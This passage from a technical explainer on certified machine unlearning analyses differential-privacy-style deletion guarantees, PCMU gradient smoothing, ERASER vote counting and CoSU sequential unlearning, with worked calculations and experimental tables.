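Suppose 20 of 100 models give the rival label. With 95% confidence, that label's true probability is below 0.277, so the guarantee covers only five deletions instead of nine. If 2,000 of 10,000 models gave the rival label, the guarantee would cover eight. Guaranteeing nine would take over 40,000 models, because the bound after nine deletions, 0.492, is close to one half. The provider can use the same models for every query but, as with bagging, the chance of an error adds up over many queries, so a busy service would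 need a much higher confidence level.

### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning applies the same kind of inequality to an update made after a deletion request. In the version that Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, use, an update gives (ε, δ)-certified unlearning if, for every set E of models,

Pr[the updated model is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the retrained model is in E] + δ,

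and the same holds with the two models swapped. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, use a variant in which the retrained model also goes through the update procedure, with an empty deletion request. Both models then contain the same kind of noise.

If we again let E be the set of models that give a query the label b, the definition limits how much more likely the updated model is to predict b than the retrained model is. The current model does not appear in the inequality, so certified unlearning alone does not justify releasing an answer before the update. The exception is a model already trained with differential privacy. Guo and Cao note that certified unlearning is then trivial, since the provider can leave the model as it is.

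The usual method has two steps. The provider first moves the parameters close to those of the retrained model, for instance with a Newton step, and proves that the remaining distance is at most some Δ. It then adds Gaussian noise to every parameter, with standard deviation

σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε.

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is 9.7 times Δ. If Δ is 0.01, the noise added to a linear model's score for a query of length 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.097. Before the noise is added, an updated score of 0.1 must have the same sign as the retrained model's score, because the two differ by at most 0.01. The noise that hides the deleted data would change the updated score's sign, and therefore the predicted label, about 15% of the time.

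Guo and Cao point out that deletion requests tend to come from particular groups or concern sensitive topics, which makes a single Newton step less accurate. The proven distance is then larger, so the provider has to add more noise. Guo and Cao replace the single step with several smaller ones, each kept within a region where the approximation is reliable. Basaran and colleagues study providers that no longer have the training data and use similar data instead. The amount of noise depends on how much the two datasets differ. Providers can only estimate this difference in practice, so the true guarantee may be weaker than the stated one. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) uses noisy fine-tuning and does not require the loss to be smooth, so it applies to deep networks.

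### Preparing for deletions during training

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Certified Machine Unlearning with Randomized Gradient Smoothing and Quantization*, propose a training method called PCMU that is meant to make later updates unnecessary. It adapts randomized smoothing, which protects a classifier against small changes to its input. A smoothed classifier labels many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. If this label has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, the answer stays the same as long as the input moves by less than

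R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Estimating the probabilities with 99.9% confidence can take 100,000 noisy copies.

PCMU smooths the average gradient of the training data instead of an input. In each training step, it does the following:

1. Compute the average gradient.
2. For each component, consider what would happen if it received Gaussian noise and were then rounded to −1, 0 or 1. The cut-offs are −σ²/2 and σ²/2.
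3. Calculate which of the three values is most likely. A formula gives the probabilities, so this requires no sampling.
4. Move the parameter against that value by a fixed step size.

A deletion changes the average gradient. If it never changes any of the most likely values, training takes exactly the same steps and ends with the same model.

With the default σ of 0.1, the cut-offs are 0.005 from zero, so 0 is never the most likely value, and each parameter moves according to the sign of its average gradient. For a component of 0.02, the probabilities are 56% for 1, 4% for 0 and 40% for −1, which gives R = 0.02. The certificate then guarantees only that a positive number stays positive if it falls by less than its own size, which is certain even without the smoothing.

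Zhang and colleagues introduce probability when they convert R into a number of deletions. They assume that the training examples follow a normal distribution and choose the number so that the average of the remaining examples stays within the allowed range with 99.73% probability. This treats the remaining examples as a random sample. Deleting unusual examples could move the average further, so the resulting deletion budget does not cover every possible set of deletions. The proof also uses σ for the spread of the data, although σ is a setting of the training method.

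The theorems cover one component of one average gradient, calculated at fixed parameters. Zhang and colleagues do not prove their claim that the whole model stays unchanged within the budget. This would require every component to keep its value in every step. On CIFAR-10, they trained LeNet, a small image network with about 60,000 parameters, for about 12,000 steps, and that is roughly 700 million values. If one changes, all later gradients are calculated at different parameters. Even with only 1,000 independent values, each with a 99.73% chance of staying the same, all of them would stay the same only 7% of the time.

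The experiments compare PCMU, trained once on all the data, with an ordinary model retrained after the deletion. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and deletion | Test accuracy, retrained | Test accuracy, PCMU | Error on deleted data, retrained | Error on deleted data, PCMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), random 10% | 88.50 | 88.34 | 11.41 | 10.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random 20% | 88.21 | 88.34 | 11.76 | 11.47 |
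| CIFAR-10, random 10% | 64.31 | 64.33 | 36.16 | 37.68 |
| CIFAR-10, random 20% | 63.29 | 64.33 | 36.89 | 35.32 |
| CIFAR-10, one whole class | 58.91 | 60.15 | 100 | 72.18 |

PCMU took 802 seconds to train on Fashion-MNIST. Ordinary training took 687 seconds, and retraining after a 10% deletion took another 629.

The two models' accuracies are close, but Zhang and colleagues did not check how often the models gave the same answer. They also did not retrain with PCMU itself to see whether the parameters stayed the same, and their tables do not include certified budgets.

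The last row shows that many predictions did change. A model trained without any images of a class cannot predict that class, so the retrained model got every deleted image wrong. PCMU got 28% of them right, so its predictions differed from the retrained model's on at least those images.

### Why ERASER counts votes instead

Hu and colleagues rejected differential privacy for ERASER because it supports only approximate unlearning, its guarantee may fail as deletions accumulate, and its noise can make the model much less accurate.

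Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) measured this loss of accuracy in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*. They trained a logistic regression on 279,306 handwritten digits from 2,480 people, using features from a frozen network. Without privacy, it was 88.4% accurate. With ε = 0.5 for the deletion of any one writer's images, accuracy fell to 76.6%, or 79.6% if they kept at most 34 images per writer. At ε = 1, the better of the two private methods reached 87.5%. According to the earlier table, a prediction whose rivals have a probability of 0.05 would withstand the deletion of two writers at ε = 1 and four at ε = 0.5.

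Hu and colleagues also left approximate updates of the constituent models to future work, because ε and δ might grow with each request. Vote counting allows an affected model to vote for anything, but after updating the model, the provider has to decide whether to count it as unaffected again. It can do so after exact retraining, but an approximately updated model may still contain some influence of the deleted data.

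Suppose each approximate update adds 0.1 to ε, with δ = 0. After one update, the probability that the model votes for a given label can differ from that of an exactly retrained model by up to 5 percentage points. After five updates to the same shard, the difference can reach 24 points, and after ten it can reach 46. A provider that counted the model as unaffected after each update would miss this growing error, and the ensemble's predictions could increasingly differ from those of one retrained without the deleted data.

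If the provider kept counting approximately updated models as affected, the affected models would soon outnumber the rest, and the provider could then certify nothing until it had retrained some of them exactly. Hu and colleagues suggest using differential privacy's rules for adding up ε and δ over several steps. When a model's total became too large, the provider could retrain that model exactly.

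### One deletion after another

Most methods for repeated certified unlearning compare the updated model with one retrained without any of the data deleted so far, and they need more noise or computation as deletions accumulate. Benarroch and colleagues instead compare each updated model with the one that the same series of updates would have produced if only the latest group of deleted records had never been in the training data.

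For each request, CoSU takes a fixed number of noisy gradient steps on the remaining data. For strongly convex objectives, each step shrinks the difference left by earlier data, so the noise does not have to grow with the number of requests. When 100 writers left one after another, average accuracy was 81.0% with five steps per request and 87.4% with 51. Exact retraining took 200 steps and reached 88.3%.

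In a test with single-record deletions, CoSU needed five steps per request, while an older method, Descent-to-Delete, needed about 340. Another older method, Langevin Unlearning, needed 474 more steps with each request and by the third was slower than full retraining. However, the older methods guarantee closeness to a fully retrained model, and CoSU does not. CoSU's reference can still contain traces of data deleted earlier, and its separate certificates do not combine into a guarantee about retraining without any of that data. They therefore cannot show that a label is the one a retrained model would probably give.

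Benarroch and colleagues tested their certificate with a membership inference attack. The attacker had to decide whether a user's data had been deleted or had never been in the training set, and knew the method, every other record, and the final model's parameters. As a worst case, the user's data consisted of 16 identical copies of a mislabeled image. They ran the whole process 1,024 times with this user and 1,024 times without.

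They measured the attack's success with μ, the parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, which is on a different scale from ε. The two cases are as hard to tell apart as two normal distributions whose averages are μ standard deviations apart. Each request had a certified limit of μ = 0.30. At that limit, a label with a 20% probability in one case has at most a 29% probability in the other. The last column below gives this maximum for each measured μ.

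| Number of requests for the user's records | Measured μ | Highest possible probability of a label that starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 39% |
| 8 | 0.91 | 53% |

The attack's measured value stayed well within the certified limit when all the records were in a single request. It rose to about three times the limit when the same records were spread over eight requests, each with its own certificate. For an ordinary writer with 101 images, the value never exceeded 0.14, even with eight requests, so the certificate is probably loose for most people.

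The certificates assume that deletion requests are independent. This assumption fails when requests come from the same user, or when one person's departure prompts a colleague to leave, because the colleague's request then reveals that the first person's data had been in the dataset. Benarroch and colleagues recommend merging related requests, or certifying them jointly if they arrive at different times. Joint certification needs more noise. For a long series of equal, related requests, their formula implies about 11 times as much with five steps per request, and 1.6 times as much with 51.

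### People who react to the model's answers

Benarroch and colleagues also assume that nobody chooses a deletion after seeing the model's output. Suppose training is equally likely to produce a model that labels a photograph "cat" or one that labels it "dog", with or without one person's data, and that person requests deletion only if the label is "dog". Every model that receives a request then labels the photograph "dog", while a retrained model would do so only half the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, certified unlearning allows a probability of at most about 55% for that label. If the provider leaves the model unchanged because its training was private, the guarantee fails for the people who request deletion.

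The earlier bound on a label's probability after retraining avoids this problem. It holds for every set of k examples, including sets people choose in response to the current model, as long as the provider retrains with new random choices.
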